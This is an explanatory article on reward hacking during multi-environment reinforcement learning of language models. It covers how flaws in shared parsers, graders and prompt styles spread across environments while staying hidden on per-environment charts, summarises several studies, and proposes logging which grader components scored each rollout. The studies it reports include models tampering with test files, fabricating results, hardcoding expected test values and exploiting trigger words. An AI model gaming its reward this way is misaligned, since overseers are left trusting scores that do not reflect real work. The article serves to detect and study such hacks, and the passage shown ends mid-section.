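# Finding reward hacks that cut across environment labels in reinforcement learning

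## Environments, graders and prompts in a training run

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. When a program or another model can check whether an answer is acceptable, the technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A single run may cover mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and long tasks in which the model operates software.

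The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. A reward hack is behaviour that earns reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task, such as writing a program that passes a coding problem's tests without solving the problem. Some hacks depend on a mistake in a single task, but others depend on scoring software that many tasks share, or on wording that recurs in prompts on unrelated subjects, so a model can earn a little undeserved reward on many tasks at once. Developers usually chart reward separately for each collection of tasks, which makes a thinly spread hack hard to see. Finding one starts with knowing what happens to a single attempt between the prompt and the reward.

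### From prompt to reward

A small training run might have four environments, named algebra, physics, puzzles and coding. An environment is a set of tasks packaged with the tools and scoring code needed to train on them, and its name is the environment label. In *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a model from the company Prime Intellect, every environment has the same structure. A dataset holds the prompts and whatever the scoring needs, such as correct answers or test cases. A procedure carries out the attempt, and one or more reward functions score it, with adjustable weights to combine their scores.

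One row of the algebra dataset contains the question "A shop sells pens at 3 euros each and charges 4 euros for delivery. How many pens can a customer get for 25 euros?" and the stored answer, 7. A prompt template adds the same instructions to every question: reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The model writes a paragraph of working and boxes a 7. An answer parser, a short program, extracts the contents of the box and discards everything else. A comparison function checks the extracted answer against the stored one and returns a reward of 1 because they match.

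That complete attempt, together with the reward it received, is a rollout. The grader is everything that turned the attempt into a reward, and each separable part of the grader, such as the parser or the comparison function, is a verifier component. The paragraph of working did not affect the reward. The grader would have returned the same 1 if the model had guessed correctly or made two errors that cancelled out.

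Other environments replace the later steps. In coding, the parser extracts a program and a test harness runs it inside a sandbox, an isolated container where faulty code can do no damage. Senghaas and colleagues run up to 15 test cases per problem. For work with no exact answer, a second language model acts as judge. In an example from Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a documentation page for the environment library OpenEnv, the judge follows a fixed prompt to rate clarity from 0 to 10, and a text pattern extracts the number from its reply. Grading with a judge therefore still involves a parser, and either the judge or the parser can be wrong.

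Training runs also chain components so that one can correct another's errors. For mathematics, Senghaas and colleagues check answers with an open-source library called math-verify. They found that rules alone rejected a "non-negligible fraction" of correct answers, so they added a judge model that re-examines every answer the rules mark as wrong. This is sensible, but it only addresses wrongful rejections. An answer that the rules wrongly accept never reaches the judge, and the judge may accept a wrong answer that the rules had rejected.

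### Four attempts at one prompt

A lone reward of 1 gives little guidance, because the prompt may have been easy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the default algorithm in Prime Intellect's training software, deals with this by having the model attempt each prompt several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a study of faulty verifiers, give the formula

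A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the reward of one attempt, μ is the average reward of the attempts at that prompt, and σ is their standard deviation. The result, A, is the attempt's advantage. Senghaas and colleagues leave out the division and use r − μ.

Suppose the model tries the pen problem four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

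| Attempt | How it ended | Reward | r − μ | (r − μ) / σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, in a box | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 8, in a box (delivery charge forgotten) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 9, in a box (delivery charge added to the budget) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 7, in a sentence, with no box | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The fourth attempt got the right answer, but the parser found no box, so training discourages it as strongly as it discourages the two wrong ones. This usually does limited harm because the model soon learns to use the box.

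The INTELLECT-3 formula also gives every token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes) in an attempt the same advantage, so training reinforces the opening phrase and layout of attempt 1 along with its correct subtraction. If attempt 1 had been wrong but a defective parser had still read a 7 from it, the numbers in the table would not change. The false success would receive an advantage of +0.75, and honest attempts that failed would receive −0.25.

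A success has a larger advantage when successes at that prompt are rarer. When a share p of the attempts at a prompt succeeds, each success has an advantage of 1 − p, or √((1 − p)/p) after dividing by the standard deviation. With the 16 attempts per prompt that Senghaas and colleagues use, a single success has an advantage of +0.94, or +3.87 after the division. When every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing; Senghaas and colleagues stop sampling prompts that the model always passes.

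This calculation compares attempts at one prompt and does not use the environment label. The resulting updates from algebra, physics, puzzles and coding all change the same model weights.

### Why one run holds many environments

NVIDIA used to train its Nemotron models on different kinds of task in separate stages. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the switch to training on them all at once, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives as a reason that training on its 21 environments together brought stable gains, whereas training on a single environment led to severe regressions on other benchmarks. *RLVE* (2025) trains on many more environments together, up to 256, drawn from a suite of 400 small generated tasks such as multiplication, sorting and finding the shortest path.

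*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) notes that adding environments dilutes each domain's learning signal, because each domain then contributes relatively few samples to any one batch. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teacher models to compensate. The dilution also means that each point on a domain's chart is based on fewer rollouts.

Developers mostly don't write each grader from scratch, which would be slow with this many environments. According to Hugging Face, environment authors used to write their own reward code and had to copy and paste any component they wanted to reuse. OpenEnv instead offers small components that authors can combine, for example by averaging several scores or by setting the reward to zero unless the code compiles. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) likewise adopts one standard framework for its many environments and verifiers. Environments can also share a judge model by default,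 because an older interface of Prime Intellect's environment library includes a judge component with a preset model that authors get unless they change the setting.

In the INTELLECT-3 run, environments with different labels share graders and infrastructure. The mathematics and science environments both use math-verify backed by a language-model judge, and the coding and software-engineering environments both run programs in the developer's own sandbox system. A single label can also cover different graders. Two software-engineering environments have three harnesses for different dataset and test-suite formats, and the logic environment contains 29 kinds of puzzles and games with various verifiers.

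Sharing a component is good engineering, since one correction reaches every user. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), which studies tests of agents that work in a computer terminal, observes that a fix discovered for one task is probably relevant to many others. However, any flaw in the shared component also affects everyone who uses it.

Dashboards nonetheless group results by environment name. Prime Intellect's documentation calls mean reward the "main signal" of a run, and its software logs that mean for the whole run and for each environment. This breakdown needs no extra labelling, because the software already needs a task identifier to send each rollout to the right scoring code. It also suits the decisions that developers have to make. Senghaas and colleagues, for example, tuned their mix of data to balance performance across domains, and a curve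 for each domain is the natural way to check that balance.

### Three ways to divide the same rollouts

In the imagined run, each training step uses 64 prompts with four attempts at each, for a total of 256 rollouts, the same number that Egashira and colleagues generate per step. The algebra and physics problems come from several older datasets. Some require the answer in a box and others require it on the last line, so each of those two environments needs two parsers. In all four environments, some prompts begin with a statement that the model is taking an exam.

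| Environment | Boxed-answer parser | Last-line parser | Code-block parser | All rollouts | With the exam opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 48 | 16 | 0 | 64 | 20 |
| Physics | 40 | 24 | 0 | 64 | 12 |
| Puzzles | 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 16 |
| Coding | 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 24 |
| Whole step | 88 | 104 | 64 | 256 | 72 |

The rows divide the rollouts by environment, and the parser columns divide them by grader component. The last column marks a prompt style, which is wording, a persona, a template or an answer format that recurs in prompts across tasks. Each division covers the same 256 rollouts, and none can be worked out from the others. The last-line parser reads 104 answers from three environments, but only a quarter of the algebra answers. A dashboard with one curve for each of the four environments has no curve for the last-line parser or the exam opening.

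Real runs have prompt styles of this kind, some of them deliberate. During the multi-environment training of *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA converted some prompts to a low-effort mode to teach the model to reason more briefly. These prompts came from mathematics, science questions and competitive coding, and at first they made up 2% of all prompts in the run. If the model behaved oddly only in that mode, the odd responses would be split among three domains and would be a small fraction of all responses in the run.

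A stratum is a group of rollouts that share some property. The 104 rollouts that the last-line parser read form one stratum, and the 72 with the exam opening form another. A stratum is hidden if no logged label marks it, so whether it is hidden depends on record-keeping as much as on the model. The parser's stratum stops being hidden once someone logs which parser read each answer.

### False positives, and how far a hack can reach

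A false positive is a rollout that the grader rewards although the task was not done. A single false positive may be an accident rather than a reward hack. For example, a model that is trying to do the task can write buggy code that happens to pass a weak set of tests. A behaviour becomes a reward hack when it earns its reward through the grader's mistake, and training then tends to reinforce it.

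Whether that can happen depends on the type of error. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what the model wrote, from systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and the output. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers at random gives the model no pattern to learn, so its error rate stays the same throughout training. If a grader instead accepts any answer containing a particular keyword, its false-positive rate can rise as the model learns to use that word. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate later on.

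In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as obtaining reward by subverting the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. They note that hacks can be identified only from the record of what the model did, not from the reward. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 transcripts of AI agents working on machine-learning research problems. The hacks arose naturally in 41 transcripts, and the researchers inserted them in the other 128.

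HackBench's taxonomy sorts hacks by how widely they apply. A general hack would work on almost any task. Examples include fabricating a results file, altering the evaluation code, training on held-out test data and leaving unfavourable results out of an average. A task-specific hack exploits the way one particular task measures success, so recognising it requires knowing what real progress on that task looks like. In one HackBench task, agents had to make a language model answer requests faster, and the score measured speed but not the quality of the answers. In another, the score could not distinguish between a method that prevents an image classifier from forgetting and a classifier that had learned nothing new to forget.

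Hacks of shared graders fit awkwardly into this scheme. Li and colleagues list a flaw in a visual-mathematics grader as task-specific. The grader's answer extraction falls back on the last number in the text, so it can find an answer to mark even in output that makes no real attempt at the problem. But the flaw has nothing to do with visual mathematics, and any environment that imported the same extraction code would inherit it. The hack would then work in all of those environments and only there, so it would be neither specific to one task nor common to nearly all tasks. The taxonomy describes research agents and was not designed to classify training runs, so it did not need to cover this case.

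Hidden stratification, a term used in studies of medical-imaging classifiers, occurs when an average conceals a group that behaves differently from the rest. A breakdown by the wrong label can conceal the group just as well. For example, four environment curves can look healthy even if there are serious problems in the 104 rollouts that the last-line parser read.

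## How a shared flaw hides from environment metrics and spreads through training

In a run with four environments and 256 rollouts per step, someone reading the logs might find a faulty parser by luck. Larger runs produce far too many rollouts to read, so developers rely on charts, which can hide such a flaw.

### Forty environments and one parser

Suppose a run has 40 environments and collects 1,000 rollouts from each in every logging window, the stretch of training that one point on a chart covers. The same answer parser reads 10% of the answers in each environment. At first, the model passes 40% of its attempts in every environment. Then it learns to give a kind of wrong answer that this parser accepts, and the pass rate on the answers the parser reads rises from 40% to 80%.

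In each environment, 900 rollouts still pass 40% of the time and 100 now pass 80% of the time. The environment's pass rate is therefore 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%. Whether a rise of four points is noticeable depends on the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two windows would vary by chance. For pass rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent rollouts, the standard error of the difference is

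√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so each environment rises by about 1.8 standard errors. For the parser's 4,000 rollouts, the standard error is 1 point and the rise is 40 points.

| Rollouts on the chart | Number per window | Before | After | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 1,000 | 40% | 44% | 1.8 |
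| Whole run | 40,000 | 40% | 44% | 11.5 |
| Shared parser | 4,000 | 40% | 80% | 40 |

A rise of 1.8 standard errors looks like ordinary learning, since training is supposed to raise pass rates. Chance would also scatter the 40 curves, with some climbing by eight points and one or two probably falling, so they wouldn't share an obvious jump. The whole-run average clearly shows that something changed, but a genuine improvement of four points would produce the same figure. The parser's curve is more informative because the answers it reads improved by 40 points while the other answers in the same environments didn't improve. Genuine learning could cause that only if the model had suddenly got better at exactly the tasks this parser reads.

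The parser's curve is more sensitive because the other 90% of the answers no longer dilute the change, which makes it ten times larger, and because having four times as many rollouts halves the standard error. A flaw is hard to notice when many environments share it and it affects a small part of each. If the same parser parsed every answer in one environment and none elsewhere, that environment's curve would jump by 40 points and someone would probably look into it.

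These margins are correct only if rollouts are independent, but rollouts on the same prompt are correlated, because attempts at an easy prompt tend to all pass and attempts at a hard one tend to all fail. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With 16 attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors become 2.9 times larger. The parser's rise shrinks from 40 standard errors to about 14, which is still unmistakable, but each environment's rise shrinks from 1.8 to about 0.6.

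### What training would do if it only filtered

This explains why nobody notices the hack, but not why it would appear in all 40 environments. A false positive in algebra can change the model's physics answers only through the weights that all the environments share. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied how sharing weights affects a wrong answer that is accepted on some prompts and rejected on others.

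They describe such an answer by its universality, the share of prompts on which the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts the same wrong response on m of N prompts, then

u = m / N

The universality u ranges from 1/N for an idiosyncratic flaw, which works on a single prompt, to 1 for a universal flaw. If the faulty parser in the 40-environment run accepted the same wrong response on every prompt it read, and no other parser accepted that response, u would be 0.1.

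Their starting point is a known result about an idealised form of training. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If training found the best possible trade-off between reward and this penalty, the probability of giving response y to prompt x would be

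π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two accepted responses have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio alone.

For example, suppose the starting model gives the correct answer to a prompt 30% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 10% of the time. With a weak penalty, ideal training moves nearly all the probability onto those two answers, giving 75% and 25%. The model now gives the wrong answer more often, but that answer still makes up a quarter of the rewarded answers, as it did before training. Li and colleagues call this share the hack fraction, defined as the probability that a rewarded response is a false positive, averaged over prompts. Ideal training filters out unrewarded responses, so the trained model has the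 same hack fraction as the starting model.

Averaging over prompts matters because the pooled share, which is all false positives divided by all rewarded rollouts, can rise under pure filtering. For example, the grader might accept 80% of attempts at an easy prompt, with 5% of the accepted ones false, and 10% of attempts at a hard prompt, with half of the accepted ones false. With equal numbers of attempts, the pooled share is 10%. If training raises both acceptance rates to 100% without changing the mix at either prompt, the pooled share rises to 27.5% because the hard prompt contributes a larger fraction of the rewarded rollouts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this effect alone added 5.7 percentage points, so a rising pooled share doesn't prove that the model has learned to hack.

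### The push from other prompts

Real training doesn't jump to the ideal solution. It takes many small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and each step for one prompt affects the answers to others. The simplest case needs only the advantages r − μ from GRPO. Suppose the model passes a share V of its attempts at every prompt and gives a certain wrong answer equally often everywhere. On a prompt that accepts this answer, its advantage is 1 − V. On a prompt that rejects it, the advantage is −V. If every prompt's update carries over equally to the others, the average push on the wrong answer is

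u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So the model becomes more inclined to give a wrong answer if the answer's universality, u, exceeds the pass rate, and less inclined if it is below the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.5, a wrong answer with u = 0.8 gets +0.4 from the prompts that accept it and −0.1 from the prompts that reject it, for a net push of +0.3. With u = 0.2, it gets +0.1 and −0.4, for a net push of −0.3.

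The push can also change sign during training. At a pass rate of 0.9, the answer with u = 0.8 gets only +0.08 from the accepting prompts, because success there is no longer unusual, and −0.18 from the rejecting ones, for a total of −0.1. Training can therefore amplify a hack early on and suppress it later, unless u = 1, in which case no prompt rejects it.

The full expression in *Wrong the Same Way* multiplies u − V by the probability of the wrong answer and by the strength of the carry-over between prompts. It also includes a smaller term for the prompt's own update, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. It doesn't include the grader's overall false-positive rate, so two graders that accept the same number of wrong answers can push a model in opposite directions, depending on whether the accepted answers are the same from prompt to prompt.

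Under this simple rule, the hack in the 40-environment run should disappear, because its universality of 0.1 minus the pass rate of 0.4 gives a push of −0.3. But models rarely give a wrong answer equally often on every prompt. A model may give the exploiting answer mainly when the prompt asks for the answer on the last line rather than in a box. Li and colleagues therefore replace u with an effective universality, which is the share of the model's total probability of giving the wrong answer that falls on accepting prompts, with more weight on prompts whose updates carry over strongly.

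If the model gives the exploiting answer on 20% of its attempts where the faulty parser is in use and on 1% elsewhere, and all updates carry over equally, the effective universality is

(0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69

The push is now about +0.29 instead of −0.3. The answer still fails on the other 90% of prompts, but the model seldom tries it there, so those prompts do little to correct it. A hack that works on a small part of every environment can survive this way if the prompt reveals which parser will read the answer.

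### Testing the idea on 64 multiplications

Li and colleagues tested this in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Each of the 64 prompts asked for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The model was a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. On each prompt, the grader accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong string, which fixed the false-positive rate at 1 in 99. They varied only how many prompts had the same wrong string, from one prompt per string (u = 1/64) to all 64 (u = 1).

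The supervised training that produced the starting model gave the accepted wrong strings an extra 3% of the probability so that the model could find the flaw during reinforcement learning. The starting model was right 44% of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the average hack fraction over ten random seeds was 0.025 at u = 1/64 and 0.160 at u = 1. True accuracy was 97.4% at u = 1/64 and 84.0% at u = 1.

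Two controls tie this difference to the shared weights. In the first, each prompt had its own separate parameters, and universality had almost no effect. Each doubling of the number of prompts with the same wrong string raised the hack fraction by 0.003, compared with 0.018 for the shared model. Separate parameters also change the kind of model, so the second control gave every prompt its own copy of the same transformer, starting from the same weights. The effect of universality again nearly vanished, and at u = 1 the copies kept an accuracy of 95.9%.

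The evidence for amplification at u = 1 is weaker than the averages suggest. The final hack fractions of the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and one very high value pulled up the mean. The median was 0.11, which is below the starting value. The result also depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates.

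| Training method | Change in hack fraction at u = 1/64 | Change at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with 8 sampled attempts per prompt | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

Hacking was more common at high universality than at low in every row, and at every learning rate where training converged. The change in hacking from its starting level crossed zero at u = 0.27 with GRPO and at u = 0.07 with plain gradient descent, so neither number is a general threshold. At u = 1 the final reward was above 0.98 in every row, so nobody could have told from the reward that one model had mostly learned to multiply and another had mostly learned the accepted wrong string.

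A separate set of runs supports the idea of effective universality. These runs used the same starting model in every condition, and it was almost equally likely to give the wrong string on each of the 64 prompts. Training then suppressed the string at every universality below 1, even at one half. In the main experiment, the starting model had favoured each wrong string on the prompts where it was accepted, which weakened the correction from the other prompts.

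They also varied universality and the false-positive rate together, each over an eightfold range. Universality explained 43% of the variation in how much the wrong answers gained or lost relative to the correct ones, and the false-positive rate explained 12%. A comparison of two patches that removed the same number of errors shows that repairs can differ in the same way.

A KL penalty holds the model near its starting mix of right and wrong answers, so it helps only when training would have made that mix worse. At u = 1/64, where ordinary training reduced hacking, a strong penalty cancelled the reduction and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

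The theory also explains averages better than single prompts. Li and colleagues compared its predictions with the exact influence of other prompts during training. The simple formula predicted the direction correctly for 53% of individual prompts, which is about chance. The version with effective universality was correct for 70%, and for 93% after averaging over the prompts in each condition. The theory leaves out the spillover between prompts from updates to other answers, and this spillover was about as large as the part the theory covers.

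The larger reservation is that the researchers have not tested the theory on a large language model. They planted the flaws instead of letting the model discover them, and a shared error in their setting is the same two-digit string each time. In a real run, a shared error might be a habit that produces different text each time, such as a way of formatting an answer.

### When a grader's errors follow a pattern

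Egashira and colleagues studied flaws of that more general kind in ordinary language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of several decimal numbers. The exact answer is easy to compute, so they could add errors to the grader and still track true performance. Some errors were random, while others had a trigger, such as a particular word anywhere in the output or an answer that was close but incorrect.

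They found three outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up near the level it reaches with a perfect grader. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it loses the ability it had. The last two columns below show the percentage of new problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Grader used in training | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
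|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

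Random errors did little damage, even when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers. Systematic false negatives were also fairly harmless, because the model could learn to avoid the formatting that caused them. Systematic false positives were harmful. When the grader accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, which left the model with nothing to learn from.

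The two trigger words led to different results because models that learned to write "Certainly" followed it with mostly sound arithmetic, while models that learned to write "python" produced something resembling a program and then an arbitrary number.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call conditional advantage. They take all outputs that contain a trigger, calculate the advantages those outputs would receive from a perfect grader, and average them. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other attempts. They trained OLMo3-7B separately on dozens of three-word triggers. "To the result" and "reason step by" each appeared in about 12% of the starting model's outputs, so they would have seemed equally risky by frequency alone. "To the result" had a positive conditional advantage, and training ended with a true reward of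 0.68. "Reason step by" had a negative one, and the true reward ended at 0.02 because the model began repeating its instructions.

Rare triggers behaved differently. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it appeared in only 6% of outputs, and the model learned to solve the problems without it, reaching a true reward of 0.89. Both how often a behaviour occurs and how it relates to real success matter, and an initial error rate doesn't properly measure either.

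One experiment modified the grader that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct value. The new grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training went worse, particularly for OLMo, probably because the one-sided error pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. An auditor who ranked the two graders by initial error rate would have chosen the more damaging one.

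The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared in OLMo3-32B. But these experiments used a single type of task, and a trigger word worked on every prompt, so they don't show what happens when only some of a run's prompts have the flaw. The 40-environment run suggests how a plateau might look in that case. If the faulty parser began to accept everything it read, each environment's pass rate would rise from 40% to 46%, and the charts would show modest progress on tasks the model had stopped learning from.

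### Flaws confined to one task

The universality experiments suggest that flaws that differ from task to task should be less dangerous than flaws that tasks share. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides a realistic example of flaws that differ. The study used 250 short programming problems from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three tests per problem. So few tests inevitably let some wrong programs pass, but a program that wrongly passes the tests for one problem is normally useless for another.

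Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with these tests as the reward, and trained matching models with a much larger set of about 105 tests per problem. A rollout counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The false positives were heavily concentrated in problems Zhang had identified as leaky before training. For the Qwen model, they made up 46% of rewarded rollouts on those problems and 2% on the others.

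The models had a chance to learn from these errors. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the larger tests. Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded rollouts didn't grow over 400 steps in any of the three models. Zhang then trained two of them for 800 steps in new runs and again found no growth, although for one the test was too weak to rule out a rise of about four percentage points.

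The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, which fits the idea that training acts as a filter and leaves in place the mistakes the tests miss. The models trained on the weak tests also did about as well on new problems as those trained on the larger test set, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Qwen. Zhang examined every measured false positive from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. Most of the rest came from problems such as time limits or defects in the larger test set.

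Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang's flaws are at the low end of the universality scale, but note that nobody has measured how universal those flaws are. The two results don't match exactly, because Li's model suppressed idiosyncratic hacks below their starting level, while Zhang's models kept them.

### Flaws present in every prompt

At the other extreme, some experiments place the same loophole in every task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. For every puzzle, the reward depended on whether a test file reported success, but the model could alter both the test file and the statement of the puzzle, so the reward didn't establish that the model had solved the original puzzle.

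A loophole that worked everywhere wasn't enough to cause hacking. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to exploit the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't learned to hack earlier, hacked in 80% to 90% of their attempts at the peak, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked at all. The model evidently also has to try the loophole often enough for training to reinforce it.

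*Right in the Right Way* (2026) supports this with another experiment on the same puzzles. In that experiment, 10% of the example solutions contained hacks, and the model quickly learned to exploit the flawed reward during reinforcement learning.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post on the company's research blog, looks more closely at how often a model has to try a hack for training to reinforce it. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of the stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, and after 100 steps it appeared in 48% of the stories and was still rising.

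Prime Intellect concludes that models learn rare hacks slowly, but that rarity doesn't make a hack safe. This seems to conflict with the fading of the phrase "let me verify", which was much more common at the start, but the rewards were different. Prime Intellect's hidden reward was added to the task reward, so using the word raised the total reward whether or not the rest of the answer was good. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so the trigger only helped when the answer was wrong. A rare hack is probably more likely to take hold if its reward adds to the reward for good work than if it only substitutes for it.

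The hack also took over sooner when the task was harder. In a related set of writing tasks with the hidden word "silver", it took over after 38 steps when the model earned task reward only for satisfying every instruction, which it almost never did, and after 77 steps when the model earned partial credit and could improve gradually. A shared hack may therefore appear first in environments where the model has stopped making progress.

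### From one kind of problem to another

In all these experiments, the hack appeared only where the loophole was already present. A model might also learn to hack on problems where the original trick doesn't work. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by giving their puzzle-trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with some of the tests visible. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, they counted how many did so by copying expected values or returning fixed ones.

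For Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose from 3% before any training to 38% after training on the puzzles. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. A language model made these judgements and agreed moderately to substantially with human raters, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Qwen2.5-7B had cheated on the puzzles by interfering with the test file, but on HumanEval the models cheated quite differently, by tailoring their programs to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. If so, fixing the component where a hack began may not remove it from the rest of the run.

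Some model families generalise less readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable grader. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt explicitly asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. The models therefore differed in how readily they used new exploits unprompted, although they were about equally able to find them.

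This result comes from supervised fine-tuning. When EleutherAI trained smaller Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt encouraged it. EleutherAI measured hacking as a gap between two graders, and some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs. The group suspects that Qwen3 models don't easily generalize hacking from one problem to another. The design of the problems may also have contributed, because with 26 types of flaw, any single exploit would have worked on only a small share of the prompts. Li and colleagues' small transformer hacked least under that condition.

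## Recording which components scored each rollout

In the 40-environment run, the faulty parser stood out only on a chart that grouped rollouts by parser. Drawing that chart requires a record of which parser read each answer. The environment label and the reward aren't enough to reconstruct that record later, because one environment may use several parsers and a developer may have changed one of them mid-run. The first step is therefore to list everything that can change a reward and log each item for every rollout.

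### One record and the table it produces

The easiest way to build the list is to follow one rollout through the code and note every point where different software, settings or hardware could have given the same output a different reward. In the imagined run with algebra, physics, puzzles and coding, the record for one physics rollout might look like this:

```
rollout:          3
environment:      physics
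prompt template:  last-line answer, version 2, exam opening
parser:           last-line parser, version 1.4
parser branch:    no answer line found, used last number in text
comparison:       numeric, tolerance 1%, match
judge:            not called
test harness:     none
sandbox image:    none
timing code:      none
tool-use bonus:   0
discard rules:    none applied
task reward:      1
final reward:     1
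```

Each component should write its own entry when it runs, because a configuration file lists only the components that could have acted on a rollout, not which branch the parser took on a particular answer. A fingerprint computed from a component's contents is a safer record of its version than a name, since a sandbox image labelled "latest" may contain different software from one week to the next.

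These records take up little space. At 500 characters each, the records for 40,000 rollouts need about 20 megabytes, while the rollout text needs 400 megabytes if each rollout is 10,000 characters long. Keeping that text as well lets an auditor run a corrected grader on old outputs.

The records form a table with a row for each rollout and a column for each component. A 1 means that the component was used to score that rollout. In the exam column, it means that the prompt had the exam opening. In this example, only physics uses a judge, which rechecks answers that the comparison function rejects.

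| Rollout | Environment | Last-line parser | Its fallback branch | Judge | Sandbox | Exam opening | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Algebra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Physics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Physics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Puzzles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Puzzles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Coding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
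| 8 | Coding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four environments has a pass rate of 50%, and the last-line parser has an unremarkable 60%. But all three rollouts that took the parser's fallback branch passed, and they came from three different environments. Eight rollouts are too few to prove anything, but the same table with 40,000 rows could be enough.

### Parsers and test harnesses

The fallback branch in the example has the same weakness as the one in HackBench's visual-mathematics grader. Parsers for programming tasks have a different weakness, because they often read test output instead of the model's response.

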